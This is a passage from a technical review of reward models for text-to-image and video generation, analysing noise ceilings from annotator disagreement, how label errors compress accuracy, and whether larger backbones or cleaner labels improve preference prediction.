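| 55% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 62.1% |
| 65% | 54.5% | 65.0% | 71.8% | 76.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 84.4% | 89.6% | 95.1% |
| 90% | 82.0% | 90.0% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

Extra votes help little when people are almost evenly split. For a pair that splits people 55–45, a panel would need more than 160 voters to raise the accuracy ceiling to 90%. The ceiling for a 50–50 pair would stay at 50% with any number of votes.

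Collecting more votes per pair raises the ceiling by making the test label more likely to match the majority's preference, but it doesn't change how many users agree with the model's ranking. If 65% of users prefer A to B, a model that ranks A higher contradicts the preference of the other 35%, whether the label comes from one vote or nine.

Researchers can raise the ceiling further by discarding pairs on which the panel disagrees. Ma and colleagues describe a 90% agreement threshold for HPDv3. If ten people vote on a pair that splits opinion 65–35, at least nine of them will choose the same image only about 9% of the time. When they do, it is the majority's true favourite in more than 99% of cases. If all the HPDv3 test pairs passed this threshold, random disagreement barely lowers the ceiling and can't explain why HPSv3 reaches only 76.9%. The 86.7% reported for HPSv3++ on the same test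 would also leave room for improvement. However, the threshold removes only random errors and close calls, not shared mistakes, because a biased panel can be unanimous.

### How wrong test labels compress scores

Errors in the test labels lower the measured accuracy of good models more than that of bad ones. Let a be a model's true accuracy, measured against correct labels, and suppose a share f of the test labels is flipped at random. The model gets credit when it is right and the label is correct, and also when it is wrong and the label is flipped:

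$$m = a(1-f) + (1-a)f = f + a(1-2f)$$

With 20% of the labels flipped, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 74%, and a perfect model scores 80%. A model that guesses still scores 50%. The gap between any two models' scores is multiplied by 1 − 2f, where f is the fraction of labels flipped, so a ten-point lead becomes a six-point lead. Researchers would need almost three times as many test pairs to detect the smaller lead with the same confidence.

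If 80% of people prefer A to B, labelling the pair with one random person's vote has the same effect as taking the majority's choice and flipping it 20% of the time. The formula therefore applies to differences of taste as well as to labelling mistakes.

A researcher who knows f can reverse the formula to estimate the true accuracy as (m − f)/(1 − 2f), but the estimate is very sensitive to f. A measured accuracy of 74% implies a true accuracy of 84% if f is 15%, 90% if f is 20%, and 98% if f is 25%.

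The formula also assumes that labels are equally likely to be wrong on pairs the model gets right and on pairs it gets wrong. But people and models often struggle with the same close pairs. Suppose half of the pairs are easy, with no wrong labels and no model errors. On the other half, 40% of the labels are wrong and the model is right 80% of the time. Overall, 20% of labels are wrong and the model's true accuracy is 90%, as before, but its measured accuracy is now 78% instead of 74%. The model seems close to the 80% ceiling, although it still gets a fifth of the hard pairs wrong.

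### What agreement between two people implies

Most papers report how often two annotators agree, and readers may take this figure for the ceiling. It is usually lower. If a share c of people prefers the more popular image, a perfect model matches one person's vote with probability c, and a second person matches it with probability c² + (1 − c)². The model's advantage is

$$c - c^2 - (1-c)^2 = (1-c)(2c-1)$$

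A perfect model matches people's votes at least as often as another person does, because it always predicts the majority choice, while a person sometimes votes with the minority. The gap is largest when people split 75–25, where the perfect model matches 75% of votes and another person matches 62.5%. A reward model can therefore predict votes more accurately than individual annotators do, even if no label contains a mistake.

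Agreement does set limits on the ceiling. Let A be the average agreement between two people across a test set. The ceiling for one vote per pair then satisfies

$$A \ \le\ C_1 \ \le\ \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

The ceiling equals A if people are unanimous on some pairs and split 50–50 on all the others. It reaches the upper limit if they split in the same proportion on every pair. Wu and colleagues measured 78.1% agreement for HPDv2, which puts the ceiling between 78% and 87%. Xu and colleagues measured 65.3% agreement among their annotators, which puts it between 65% and 78%. These ranges come from applying the formula to the published agreement figures and do not appear in the papers.

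### What the TASTE votes allow

To narrow such a range, a researcher needs several votes on each pair. Zhu and colleagues have five for TASTE, their dataset of designers' choices, and they calculated two ceilings from them. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. The first ceiling is the average majority share:

$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.6 = 0.741$$

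The second assumes a model that always picks the winner of unanimous and 4–1 votes and guesses on the rest:

$$0.173 + 0.361 + 0.466 \times 0.5 = 0.767$$

The arithmetic is correct, but neither result is the highest accuracy a model could reach. If the designers were replaced by five people flipping coins, no model could predict their choices more than half the time, so a valid formula should give 0.5. Both formulas instead give 0.6875, the average share of votes the majority gets when five people vote at random.

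Zhu and colleagues describe the 0.741 as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. But their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority, which matters most when the vote is close. After a 3–2 vote, each of the three designers on the winning side faces a 2–2 tie among the other four, and each of the two on the losing side faces a 3–1 majority against them. If a tie counts as half a match, a designer matches the others 30% of the time on these pairs, instead of 60%. The corrected average, which is not in the paper, is

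$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.3 = 0.602$$

For coin flippers, the same calculation gives exactly 0.5.

The 0.767 figure assumes that a perfect model can only guess on 3–2 pairs. That is too pessimistic, because a panel of five will often split 3–2 even when 70% of all designers prefer the same design, and a good model would then be right more often than not. The figure also assumes that a perfect model gets every 4–1 pair right, which is too optimistic because some 4–1 votes occur by chance when designers as a group are evenly divided.

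A better estimate has to start from how designers in general would split on each pair. Two TASTE designers agreed on 57.6% of pairs. If the split were the same on every pair, that agreement rate would imply a split of about 69.5% to 30.5%. A perfect model would then match a single designer's vote 69.5% of the time and the majority of five about 83% of the time. Zhu and colleagues do not report the 83% figure, which is again calculated from the published votes.

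This estimate is probably too high, because the pairs seem to differ in how evenly designers split on them. If designers split 69.5% to 30.5% on every pair, 16.5% of panels would be unanimous and 44.9% would split 3–2. The real panels produced more of both results. All three published shares would fit if designers split 79–21 on 47% of the pairs and 50–50 on the rest, but a perfect model would then match the five-vote majority only 70% of the time. Across all mixtures that fit the published shares exactly, the ceiling lies between about 70% and 81%, and sampling error widens this range somewhat.

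The same method implies that a sixth designer from outside the panel would match the panel's majority about 62% of the time, whichever mixture is correct. The best possible model would be roughly 8 to 20 percentage points more accurate than a typical designer.

### The reward model trained on TASTE

Zhu and colleagues also used the TASTE votes to train a small network for each criterion on top of Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, a network that turns text and images into lists of numbers and whose weights they kept fixed. The first version scored each design separately, like an ordinary reward model, and its best variant matched the panel majority on 58.3% of validation pairs. The second version received both designs at once, predicted the winner directly, and reached 61.1%.

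Zhu and colleagues place this result 13 points below their ceiling of 0.741. By the corrected figures, the model is about as good as a single designer and 9 to 20 points short of the best possible model. It therefore has little room to improve if the limit is a single designer's accuracy, but substantial room if the limit is the best possible model's.

They also suggest that separate scores impose a structural limit, because a difference between two scores can't represent a judgement that depends on both designs together. In principle, separate scores would lose very little accuracy here. A single score per design can reproduce any set of majority votes without a Condorcet cycle. Only 84 of the 720 prompts had such a cycle, and on each of these the scores have to contradict only one of the six votes, so the right scores could match 98% of the panel's majority votes. The second version may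 still extract more from the fixed network's features, but its gain of 2.8 points is modest, given that results in the earlier tests of training settings varied by about a point.

The unanimous pairs show more clearly that disagreement is not the main obstacle for this model. It was right on 65.3% of the unanimous pairs, 60.0% of the 4–1 pairs and 60.2% of the 3–2 pairs. Some votes are unanimous by chance, so a perfect model would get between 90% and 98% of the unanimous pairs right under the mixtures that fit the data. Mistaken test labels could therefore explain only a small part of the trained model's errors on these pairs, and the rest must come from the model or the data it learned from.

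Zhu and colleagues also advise treating any accuracy above 78% on this data as suspicious, since test answers may have leaked into the training set, for example. The vote splits allow a ceiling of up to 81%, so a score between 78% and 81% would be worth checking but is possible.

### Early reward models against people

In 2023, three early papers on reward models compared them with human judges. Each paper used a different kind of human baseline.

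| Test | Human baseline | Human accuracy | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, 40 prompts | One annotator predicts another's choice | 65.3% | ImageReward: 65.3% |
| HPDv2 | One annotator predicts another's choice | 78.1% | HPS v2: 83.3% |
| HPDv2 | One annotator predicts the averaged ranking | 85.0% | HPS v2: 83.3% |
| Pick-a-Pic | Outsiders predict the user's choice | 68.0% | PickScore: 70.5% |

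Xu and colleagues measured agreement on a small sample of 778 pairs. ImageReward matched an individual annotator exactly as often as another annotator did, and it matched the majority of the annotators more often, on 70.5% of pairs. This is expected of a model that has learned some of what the annotators have in common, but the 70.5% figure had a wide reported spread of 18.6 points.

HPS v2 beat the individual annotators in HPDv2 by five points. Wu and colleagues explain that the model learned from many people and so could pick up their average preference, as expected from the arithmetic above. The comparison slightly favours the model, because the researchers chose its training settings to maximise accuracy on the same test set.

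How much HPS v2 could still improve depends on which labels it was tested against. A single annotator agreed with the averaged ranking on 85.0% of pairs, so a model that always predicted the averaged ranking would match a single annotator's votes about 85.0% of the time. If the test labels are individual votes, this is a good estimate of the ceiling. HPS v2 was within two points of it, and HPSv3, which scored 85.4% on HPDv2 in 2025, would have reached it. If the labels are the averaged rankings of ten people, the ceiling is higher and both models still had room to improve. The results table lists one accuracy per model but not the type of label used.

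Kirstain and colleagues called PickScore's performance superhuman because it beat the human experts on the Pick-a-Pic test. The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that PickScore outperformed only people who did not know what the user had in mind. PickScore did not have this information either, but it was trained on more than half a million choices by users of the same app. The experts had no comparable practice at guessing what these users like.

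The treatment of ties may also have helped PickScore. A model declares a tie when its two predicted probabilities are close enough, and Kirstain and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each model its best accuracy on the validation set. The experts could also declare ties, but their judgments were not adjusted in this way. The half-point rule for ties rewards caution. If 68 of the 500 test labels were ties, a judge who always declared a tie would score 56.8%, the same as both the random baseline and an aesthetics predictor.

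PickScore's lead of 2.5 points is also uncertain, because the test set has only 500 examples. The lead amounts to 12 or 13 more correct answers, and sampling error alone is about two points for each score. Kirstain and colleagues report a variation of 0.142 for PickScore, but they trained it three times and tested it on the same examples, so this figure does not include sampling error.

PickScore's 70.5% exceeded the experts' 68.0%, and Ma and colleagues list HPSv3 at 72.8% on the same test, so neither of the lower scores was the ceiling. The real ceiling is unknown because each test label is one user's choice, and nobody asked those users to judge the pairs again or asked other people who shared their intentions to judge them.

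### Has the ImageReward test reached its ceiling?

Scores on the ImageReward test set, which has 466 prompts and 6,399 comparisons, have hardly improved since 2023. That year, ImageReward scored 65.1% and HPS v2 scored 65.7%. In a comparison that Ma and colleagues published in 2025, HPSv3 scored 66.8%. The best score was 67.5%, from MPS, which Zhang and colleagues had trained on the MHP dataset in 2024. But on the HPDv3 test, HPSv3 beat ImageReward by 18 points.

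Sampling error could explain the smallest of these differences. If all 6,399 comparisons were independent, the standard error of each score would be about 0.6 points. The actual error is larger because the comparisons come from rankings that share images. The 0.7-point gap between MPS and HPSv3 is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

A perfect reward model could score as high as 78% even though annotators agreed with each other only 65.3% of the time, because that rate measures how well one person's choice predicts another's. Annotator disagreement may therefore not explain why the models' scores level off very close to 65.3%. Xu and colleagues also measured agreement on a separate set of 40 prompts. For the test set, they chose prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers. If these annotators were more consistent than the rest, the test set has a higher ceiling than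 agreement on the 40 prompts would imply.

On the same 40 prompts, the annotators' majority choice matched an individual researcher's choice on 73.4% of pairs. A researcher and an annotator agreed 65.3% of the time, as often as two annotators did, so the researchers can stand in for new annotators. A model that reproduced the annotators' majority would then match a new annotator's vote about 73% of the time, six points above MPS. That may be near the ceiling, but the estimate is rough because the researchers' agreement with the majority varied by 6.2 points.

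Differences in training data could make accuracy level off below the ceiling. ImageReward learned from the same group of annotators who labelled the test, but its backbone and training methods date from 2023. HPS v2 and MPS learned from other annotators' choices, and HPSv3 learned mainly from HPDv3 and HPDv2. These annotators had different instructions from ImageReward's, and a model trained on other priorities will contradict some of the test labels however well it has learned its own data.

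A reward model's accuracy still depends on its backbone. Ma and colleagues trained three backbones on the data they used for HPSv3, and accuracy on the ImageReward test was 57.9% for the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, 62.4% for CLIP and 66.8% for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. Something other than the test labels limited the weaker models, but the comparison can't show whether that was also true of the strongest one.

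The available evidence therefore favours a mismatch between training and test labels over a hard ceiling, but does not prove it. Researchers could test the mismatch explanation by training a current vision-language model on ImageReward's own training labels. They could measure the ceiling by collecting ten new votes on each of a few hundred test pairs, from annotators who follow the original instructions.

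## Does a larger reward model predict preferences better when the data stay the same?

Since 2025, several teams have trained reward models of different sizes on the same preference pairs, and the larger models usually predicted preferences better. If the labels were limiting accuracy, the larger models should have done no better than the small ones. It is much less clear how much of the gain came from size itself, and whether the gains had begun to level off.

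### The experiment that would settle it

The best test would be to train four sizes of one backbone family on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of a dataset, then score the sixteen reward models on test pairs with a known noise ceiling. Repeating the experiment with cleaned labels would separate the effect of data quality from the effect of data quantity.

Researchers who study how language models improve with scale often describe such a grid as a sum of three sources of error:

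$$\text{error} = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pairs. E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, including the disagreement in the test labels. Suppose E is 20 points and the size and data terms are 8 points each, so accuracy is 64%. A larger model that halves the size term would raise accuracy to 68%, and so would a larger dataset that halves the data term. If the size term were only half a point, the same larger model would gain a quarter of a point, and the curve of accuracy against model size would look flat.

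The formula treats size and data as independent. In practice a small network may be unable to use extra data, and a large one may overfit until it has enough. The possible explanations therefore predict different patterns:

| What limits accuracy | Larger model, same data | Better data, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No gain | Gain at every size |
| Capacity | Gain | No gain for small models |
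| Both together | Gain, larger with better data | Gain, larger for big models |
| Disagreement in the test labels | No gain | No gain |

Most published comparisons vary model size but use only one dataset. If accuracy rises with size, the data were not the only limit on the smaller models. If accuracy stays flat, the cause could be the data, the test labels or a weakness that all the backbones share.

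### Three backbones on HPSv3's data

Ma and colleagues trained three backbones on the 1.5 million pairs that they used for HPSv3 in 2025, and measured preference accuracy on four tests:

| Backbone | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 62.4% | 63.9% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 57.9% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

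The seven-billion-parameter model is the most accurate on every test, and on HPDv3 it beats the two-billion-parameter model from the same family by 10.6 points. Both were trained on the same labels, so those labels contained information that the smaller model did not capture. This is strong evidence that a better backbone can improve accuracy with existing data, but it doesn't show whether a model with more than seven billion parameters would be more accurate still.

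Parameter count alone does not explain the scores in the table. Qwen2-VL-2B is larger than CLIP ViT-H/14, which has about one billion parameters, but it scored lower on three of the four tests. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining. Comparing the two Qwen models comes closest to testing the effect of size because they belong to the same family, although their pretraining differs too. The loss function matters little by comparison, since changing it shifted the 7B model's HPDv3 score by only 0.6 points.

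The CLIP result also looks too low. PickScore and HPS v2, two reward models from 2023, use the same size of CLIP and were not trained on HPDv3, but they score 65.6% and 65.3% on its test. The CLIP model scores 63.5%, even though its training data included 652,000 pairs from HPDv3. It was also trained on 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, but it scores 63.9% on that dataset's test, where PickScore scores 70.5%. The 2B model's result on ImageReward is suspicious too, because CLIP scores 57.1% there without any preference training.

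One possible reason is that Ma and colleagues trained all three backbones under the same conditions, which may have suited the 7B model best. Another is that the combined datasets contain conflicting standards that a small model can't fit all at once. If the first explanation is right, tuning each backbone separately would narrow the gaps, so the 10.6 points are an unreliable estimate of how much size contributes.

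Ma and colleagues also trained their 7B design on HPDv2 alone. Together with HPS v2, which learned from HPDv2 with a CLIP backbone, this gives a rough two-by-two grid of accuracy on the HPDv3 test:

| Backbone | Trained on HPDv2 | Trained on the HPSv3 mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.6% | 76.9% |

Replacing CLIP with the 7B backbone raises accuracy by 1.3 points when both are trained on the older data, and by 13.4 points when both are trained on the newer data. The newer data raise the 7B model's accuracy by 10.3 points but don't improve CLIP's. The 7B model trained on the newer data also scores highest on the other three tests. On Pick-a-Pic it reaches 72.8%, while the other three combinations all score about 64%.

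We would expect this pattern if model and data limit accuracy together, so that improving one helps only when the other is good enough. But the grid is a rough comparison, because HPS v2 comes from a different team with its own training settings and another cell uses the suspiciously weak CLIP model. The mixture is also larger and broader than HPDv2, and it includes training pairs from the same datasets as the tests, so we can't tell from the grid which of these properties helped.

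*DiT-Reward* (2026) compares two sizes more cleanly, using reward models built on the networks inside text-to-image generators instead of on CLIP or a vision-language model. With the same training data, objective and tests, moving from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters) to Large (8.1 billion) raised accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0% on ImageReward, from 60.9% to 66.7% on Pick-a-Pic, from 79.7% to 85.6% on HPDv2 and from 71.5% to 77.6% on HPDv3. The two generators may differ in more than size, but accuracy rose by six to nine points on every test with a different type of backbone, which makes it less likely that the Qwen result was peculiar to one training run.

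Factors other than size also affect accuracy, though. *HPSv3++* beat HPSv3 by almost ten points on the HPDv3 test with a backbone of nearly the same size. It has new data, a new training procedure and a new backbone, and its score can also depend on how capable the image's generator is.

### From one billion to 26 billion parameters

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, covers the widest range of model sizes. It builds reward models on five sizes of InternVL, a family of vision-language models. The main design takes two images for the same prompt and outputs whether one is better than the other. The reward is the probability it assigns to "yes".

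They measured accuracy on 2,500 held-out pairs from their own data and on more than 4,000 pairs from public datasets, including ImageReward's. They also used each reward model to train two image generators, FLUX.1-dev and their own Seedream 3.0. People then scored the images out of 100 on whether they contained the key elements of 240 prompts.

| Reward model | Accuracy on own data | Accuracy on public data | FLUX.1-dev's score | Seedream 3.0's score |
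|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Preference accuracy rose with model size, but unevenly. On ByteDance's own data, the 4B model scored four points lower than the 2B model. Each score has a sampling error of only about one point, so the drop probably reflects differences between the backbones or between training runs. On public data, accuracy rose by less than three points from 1B to 8B and then by nine points from 8B to 26B. Accuracy shows no sign of leveling off, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from the 26B model.

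The 26B model may also have a much larger image encoder than the smaller models. If the backbones are InternVL 2.5, the version the paper cites, the 26B model's encoder has about six billion parameters, while the smaller models all use one with about 300 million. The larger encoder could then explain the jump in accuracy, and adding parameters to the language part of the model might not have the same effect. Wu, Gao and colleagues do not state how many pairs they trained on, so the results can't show how much data a 26B reward model needs.

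How much a generator gained from a larger reward model depended on the generator. FLUX.1-dev got more than half of its total improvement from the 1B reward model and only 1.2 points from increasing the reward model's size beyond 2B. Seedream 3.0 gained little from the two smallest reward models but gained 3.2 points between 8B and 26B, the largest size. A version of Seedream with about a fifth of the parameters gained 1.8 points from the same increase.

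Wu, Gao and colleagues also trained the video generator Seedance 1.0 with reward models of different sizes. Judges compared videos made before and after training, and the score is the share of comparisons that the trained version won minus the share it lost. For videos made from text, the score rose steadily from 28% with the 1B reward model to 49% with the 26B one. For videos made from a starting image, it rose from 29% to 47%. These results show that the larger reward models were more useful for training, but not that they predicted human choices about videos better, because the paper doesn't report how accurately they did so. The paper also claims that larger reward models are harder for generators to exploit, which is a separate question from both usefulness in training and accuracy.

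The paper directly compares improving the training data with enlarging the model. When the researchers added written explanations of why one image was better than the other to the 8B reward model's training data, Seedream's score rose from 81.6 to 83.6. Using the 26B reward model without the explanations raised the score from 81.6 to 84.8. The gain from the explanations was therefore over 60% of the gain from tripling the model's size. But a stronger vision-language model, SEED-VL 1.5, wrote the explanations, so part of the apparent gain from better data comes from that model's capacity.

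### Does accuracy stop rising at eight billion parameters?

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that its largest video reward model had too little training data. Annotators marked each video as pass or fail instead of comparing two videos. The researchers then formed pairs by treating every pass as better than every fail, even across prompts, and added pairs of passes as ties. They trained three sizes of InternVL3 on these pairs. In the table, "other generators" means videos from systems such as Veo 3 and Wan 2.2, which supplied no training videos.

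| What the reward model judges | Test videos | 1B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and deformed subjects | Same source as training | 76.25% | 78.48% | 78.57% |
| Physics and deformed subjects | Other generators | 77.65% | 81.43% | 81.71% |
| Match with the text | Same source as training | 77.48% | 79.02% | 78.83% |
| Match with the text | Other generators | 58.45% | 63.46% | 65.29% |

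Accuracy rises from 1B to 8B in every row, but barely changes from 8B to 14B in three of the four. Lian and colleagues suggest that the 8B model may already have enough capacity for the task, and that the 14B model probably needs a larger or more varied dataset to improve.

But the steps between sizes are unequal. Going from 1B to 8B doubles the parameters three times, while going from 8B to 14B is less than one doubling. If accuracy kept rising at the same rate per doubling, the last step would add only 0.6 points to the first row of the table. The actual gain was 0.1, so there is some slowing, but the difference is small. For matching the text on other generators' videos, the same calculation gives an expected gain of 1.3 points, and the actual gain was 1.8, so improvement on that test did not slow.

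Differences of a few tenths of a point are also hard to trust when they come from single training runs. When Lian and colleagues changed which layers of the 14B model they used to compute the score, its accuracy on physics and deformity ranged from 78.1% to 78.6% on familiar videos and from 80.3% to 81.7% on other generators' videos. Both ranges are wider than the gap between the 8B and 14B models.

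The paper is also inconsistent about the 8B model. Its main results list a reward model with the same accuracy as the 8B model on familiar videos (78.48% and 79.02%), but with 80.08% and 60.25% on other generators' videos instead of 81.43% and 63.46%. If 60.25% is the correct accuracy for matching the text, the gain was 1.8 points from 1B to 8B and 5.0 points from 8B to 14B, which would reverse the conclusion about diminishing returns on this test.

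Lian and colleagues also cite the margin, the average gap between the scores of passing and failing videos, as evidence of a data limit. On other generators' videos, it shrank from 5.51 at 8B to 5.19 at 14B for physics and deformity, and from 0.92 to 0.71 for matching the text. They take this as a possible sign that the 14B model overfits, but accuracy rose in both cases. The margin can also shrink because a model has become less overconfident, and we can't tell from the margin alone which explanation is right.

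The explanation may still be right, but the experiment did not test it, because all three models trained on the same amount of data. A first test would be to retrain the 8B and 14B models on half of the pairs. If the 14B model is short of data, it should lose more accuracy than the 8B model.

Other comparisons in *SoliReward* show that accuracy depends on more than parameter count. On familiar videos of physics and deformity, a reward model that used the standard method of scoring from the last layer was 74.7% accurate, while one that combined information from several layers reached 78.5% with the same training labels. This 3.8-point gain is larger than the 2.2-point difference between the 1B and 8B models. On other generators' videos, with each model using four layers, the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL was 76.4% accurate, compared with 77.8% for the older 2B version of Qwen2-VL.

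A plateau is easier to interpret when the question has a right answer, such as whether objects are where the prompt says they should be. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL to judge such spatial relations. Preference accuracy was 89.1% at 3B, 95.8% at 7B and 97.3% at 32B. Moving from 3B to 7B removed over 60% of the errors, and moving to 32B removed about a third of the rest. Returns diminished, but the 32B model was still better than the 7B model, and at most 2.7 points remained for further improvement. The researchers used the 7B model to train generators because it cost less to run.

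### Larger models without preference training

Zhu and colleagues found almost no benefit from model size when they asked vision-language models to judge the graphic designs in TASTE. Qwen3-VL agreed with the majority of the five designers on 53.0% of pairs at 4B parameters, 53.9% at 8B and 53.6% at 32B. Guessing would score 50%, and sampling error could explain the differences between sizes.

The larger models gave more consistent answers, but those answers matched the designers' preferences less often, and the two changes cancel out almost exactly in the overall figures. Zhu and colleagues presented each pair twice, with the images in opposite orders, and counted a contradictory answer as half right. The 4B model contradicted itself on 77.5% of pairs, the 8B model on 67.9% and the 32B model on 46.3%. Among the consistent answers, agreement with the designers fell from 63.0% to 61.3% and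 then 56.7%. A plausible reason for this drop is that the larger model answers many more pairs consistently, and the extra pairs are harder.

None of these judges was trained on the designers' votes, so a larger model could do better only if its general training had already brought it closer to a designer's taste. The result therefore shows how well existing knowledge carries over to a new kind of judgement. It does not show how accurate a 32B model would become after training on TASTE.

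Even a little training on the right labels helped more than model size did. Zhu and colleagues trained small networks on top of a fixed 2B backbone, and the simplest of these reached 58.3%, above the untrained 32B judge. Widening the networks did not help, but this is only weak evidence against a capacity limit, because a wider network cannot recover details that the fixed backbone has discarded.

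When Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, a method that adjusts the backbone through a small set of extra weights, accuracy fell to 52.8%. TASTE has only 4,320 pairs, so overfitting is a likely cause, though poor training settings could also explain the drop. If the model did overfit, the data limited its accuracy because there were too few votes to make use of its capacity.

*Read It Back* (2026) also used vision-language models without preference training, but it evaluated the generators trained on their scores rather than the models' preference accuracy. Within the Qwen3-VL family, moving from 8B to 30B improved every measure, but moving to 235B caused a clear drop. Errors in human preference labels cannot explain the drop, because the reward models were not trained on such labels. Pretrained models without instruction tuning sometimes worked better than instruction-tuned versions, so a backbone's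 training can matter more than its size.

### Text judges trained on consistent labels

When a reward model disagrees with human labels, it is hard to tell whether the model is weak or the labels are noisy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) avoided much of this problem in a study of creative writing, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They first trained a language model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, labeled by which story had more votes. This model matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its labels on almost 22,000 pairs to train judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

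The smaller judges therefore had a single labeller to imitate, with no disagreement between people, but their size still mattered. When the judges were used to train a 4B story writer, larger judges that answered without written reasoning produced writers that the 32B model rated more highly. This benefit continued for judges larger than the writer. The effect of size was less regular for judges that reasoned before answering. These ratings measure how useful the judges were in training, and Raychev and colleagues caution that accuracy on fixed pairs did not reliably predict this usefulness.

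The training method made a very large difference to a judge's accuracy, even when its size was fixed. Without training, a 4B judge that reasoned before answering matched 60.0% of the 32B model's labels. Training it to imitate a larger model's written reasoning raised this to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning, which rewarded the judge for reaching the right verdict, raised it to 83.2%. If the researchers had tried only imitation, they might have blamed the labels or the judge's size for a failure caused by the training method.

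Their experiment varied the judges' size but not the number of labelled pairs. A similar experiment on images could vary both. A researcher could use a large reward model to label as many image pairs as needed, flip a known share of the labels, and train models of several sizes on each version. This could measure the effects of size, quantity and random errors, but not the effect of biases that people share, because the large model's own mistakes would be treated as correct.

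## Do more labels or cleaner labels make a reward model more accurate?

Extra labels can make up for random mistakes, but not for mistakes that most annotators share. A developer can collect more judgements, change the question that annotators answer, remove doubtful labels, or train with a loss that allows for errors. Which of these helps depends on where the errors come from.

### What random errors cost

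Suppose a share p of careful people prefers image A to image B, and annotators record the wrong choice at random with probability e, whatever the pair. Without errors, A's lead in the labels (its share minus B's) would be 2p − 1. With errors, it is

$$(1-2e)(2p-1)$$

A still leads as long as e is below one half, but a smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance. The number of labels it takes to detect a lead grows with one over its square. For fairly close pairs, random errors therefore multiply the labels a model needs by about

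$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

This factor is 1.6 at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. For example, if careful people split 60–40 on a pair, it takes about 65 votes for a 95% chance that the majority favours the image most of them prefer, and about 185 votes with 20% random errors. A reward model doesn't need all these votes on one pair, because it can pool evidence from many similar pairs.

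The same arithmetic suggests that a labelling budget is better spent on new pairs than on repeat judgements of the same pairs, unless the images are expensive to make. Suppose a developer can pay for 300,000 judgements, of which one in five is a random error. One judgement on each of 300,000 pairs is worth about as much as 108,000 clean labels. If three people instead judge each of 100,000 pairs and the developer keeps the majority's choice, the error rate falls to 10.4%, but the data are worth only about 63,000 clean labels. This applies only to training data, because extra votes on a test set raise the noise ceiling.

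The calculation assumes that the model averages over the errors. A network that memorises individual wrong labels needs even more data.

### Errors that more data can't fix

Annotators often make mistakes in one direction. Let a be the probability that someone who would choose A on careful reflection records B, and b the probability of the opposite mistake. A's share of the labels is then

$$p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b$$

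Suppose 80% of people would prefer image A, which shows a normal hand, to image B, which has more attractive lighting but six fingers, if they looked carefully. If half of those people miss the extra finger and choose B, and nobody makes the opposite mistake, A gets only 40% of the labels. Collecting more labels with the same errors will only make the reward model more likely to score B above A.

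Smaller biases can also reverse a ranking when preferences are more evenly split. If a is 30% and b is 10%, A gets most of the labels only when more than two thirds of careful people prefer it.

Errors can also be concentrated on hard pairs. Suppose 20% of all labels are wrong, but every error falls on the harder half of the pairs, where 40% of labels are wrong. Applying the formula to the 20% average gives 2.8 times as many labels, but the hard half needs 25 times as many. Developers often care most about getting these hard pairs right, because two images from one good generator tend to be close in quality.

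### A controlled test with text

The closest thing to a controlled test of these effects comes from text models. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, so they knew the correct label for every pair of answers. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, formed 300 pairs per prompt, and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 pairs.

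In the clean version, the answer labelled as preferred is always the one the judge scores higher. For the two smaller models, the researchers also made a noisy version by drawing each label at random using the Bradley–Terry probability, and 33.6% of these labels differed from the clean ones.

The study measured how useful the reward models were, not their preference accuracy. For each of 128 new prompts, each model picked the best of N answers, and the researchers recorded how much higher the judge's score was for that answer than for the average answer. They tried values of N up to 8,192 and kept the one that gave the largest gain.

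The gain grew very slowly with the number of pairs M, and closely followed the curve

$$\text{gain} = c + d\sqrt{\log M}$$

where c and d are constants fitted to the results. For the 0.6B model with clean labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation between training sizes, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%. On the fitted curve, doubling the data from 150,000 to 300,000 pairs adds only about a tenth of the total gain from 600 to 300,000.

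Aouad and colleagues explain this shape with a simple model in which the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a bell curve. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, so even a perfect learner can only pick the best of those. The best of n draws rises slowly with n: on average, it is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and q the share of answers that suit a given prompt, the gain can be at most

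$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2qM)}$$

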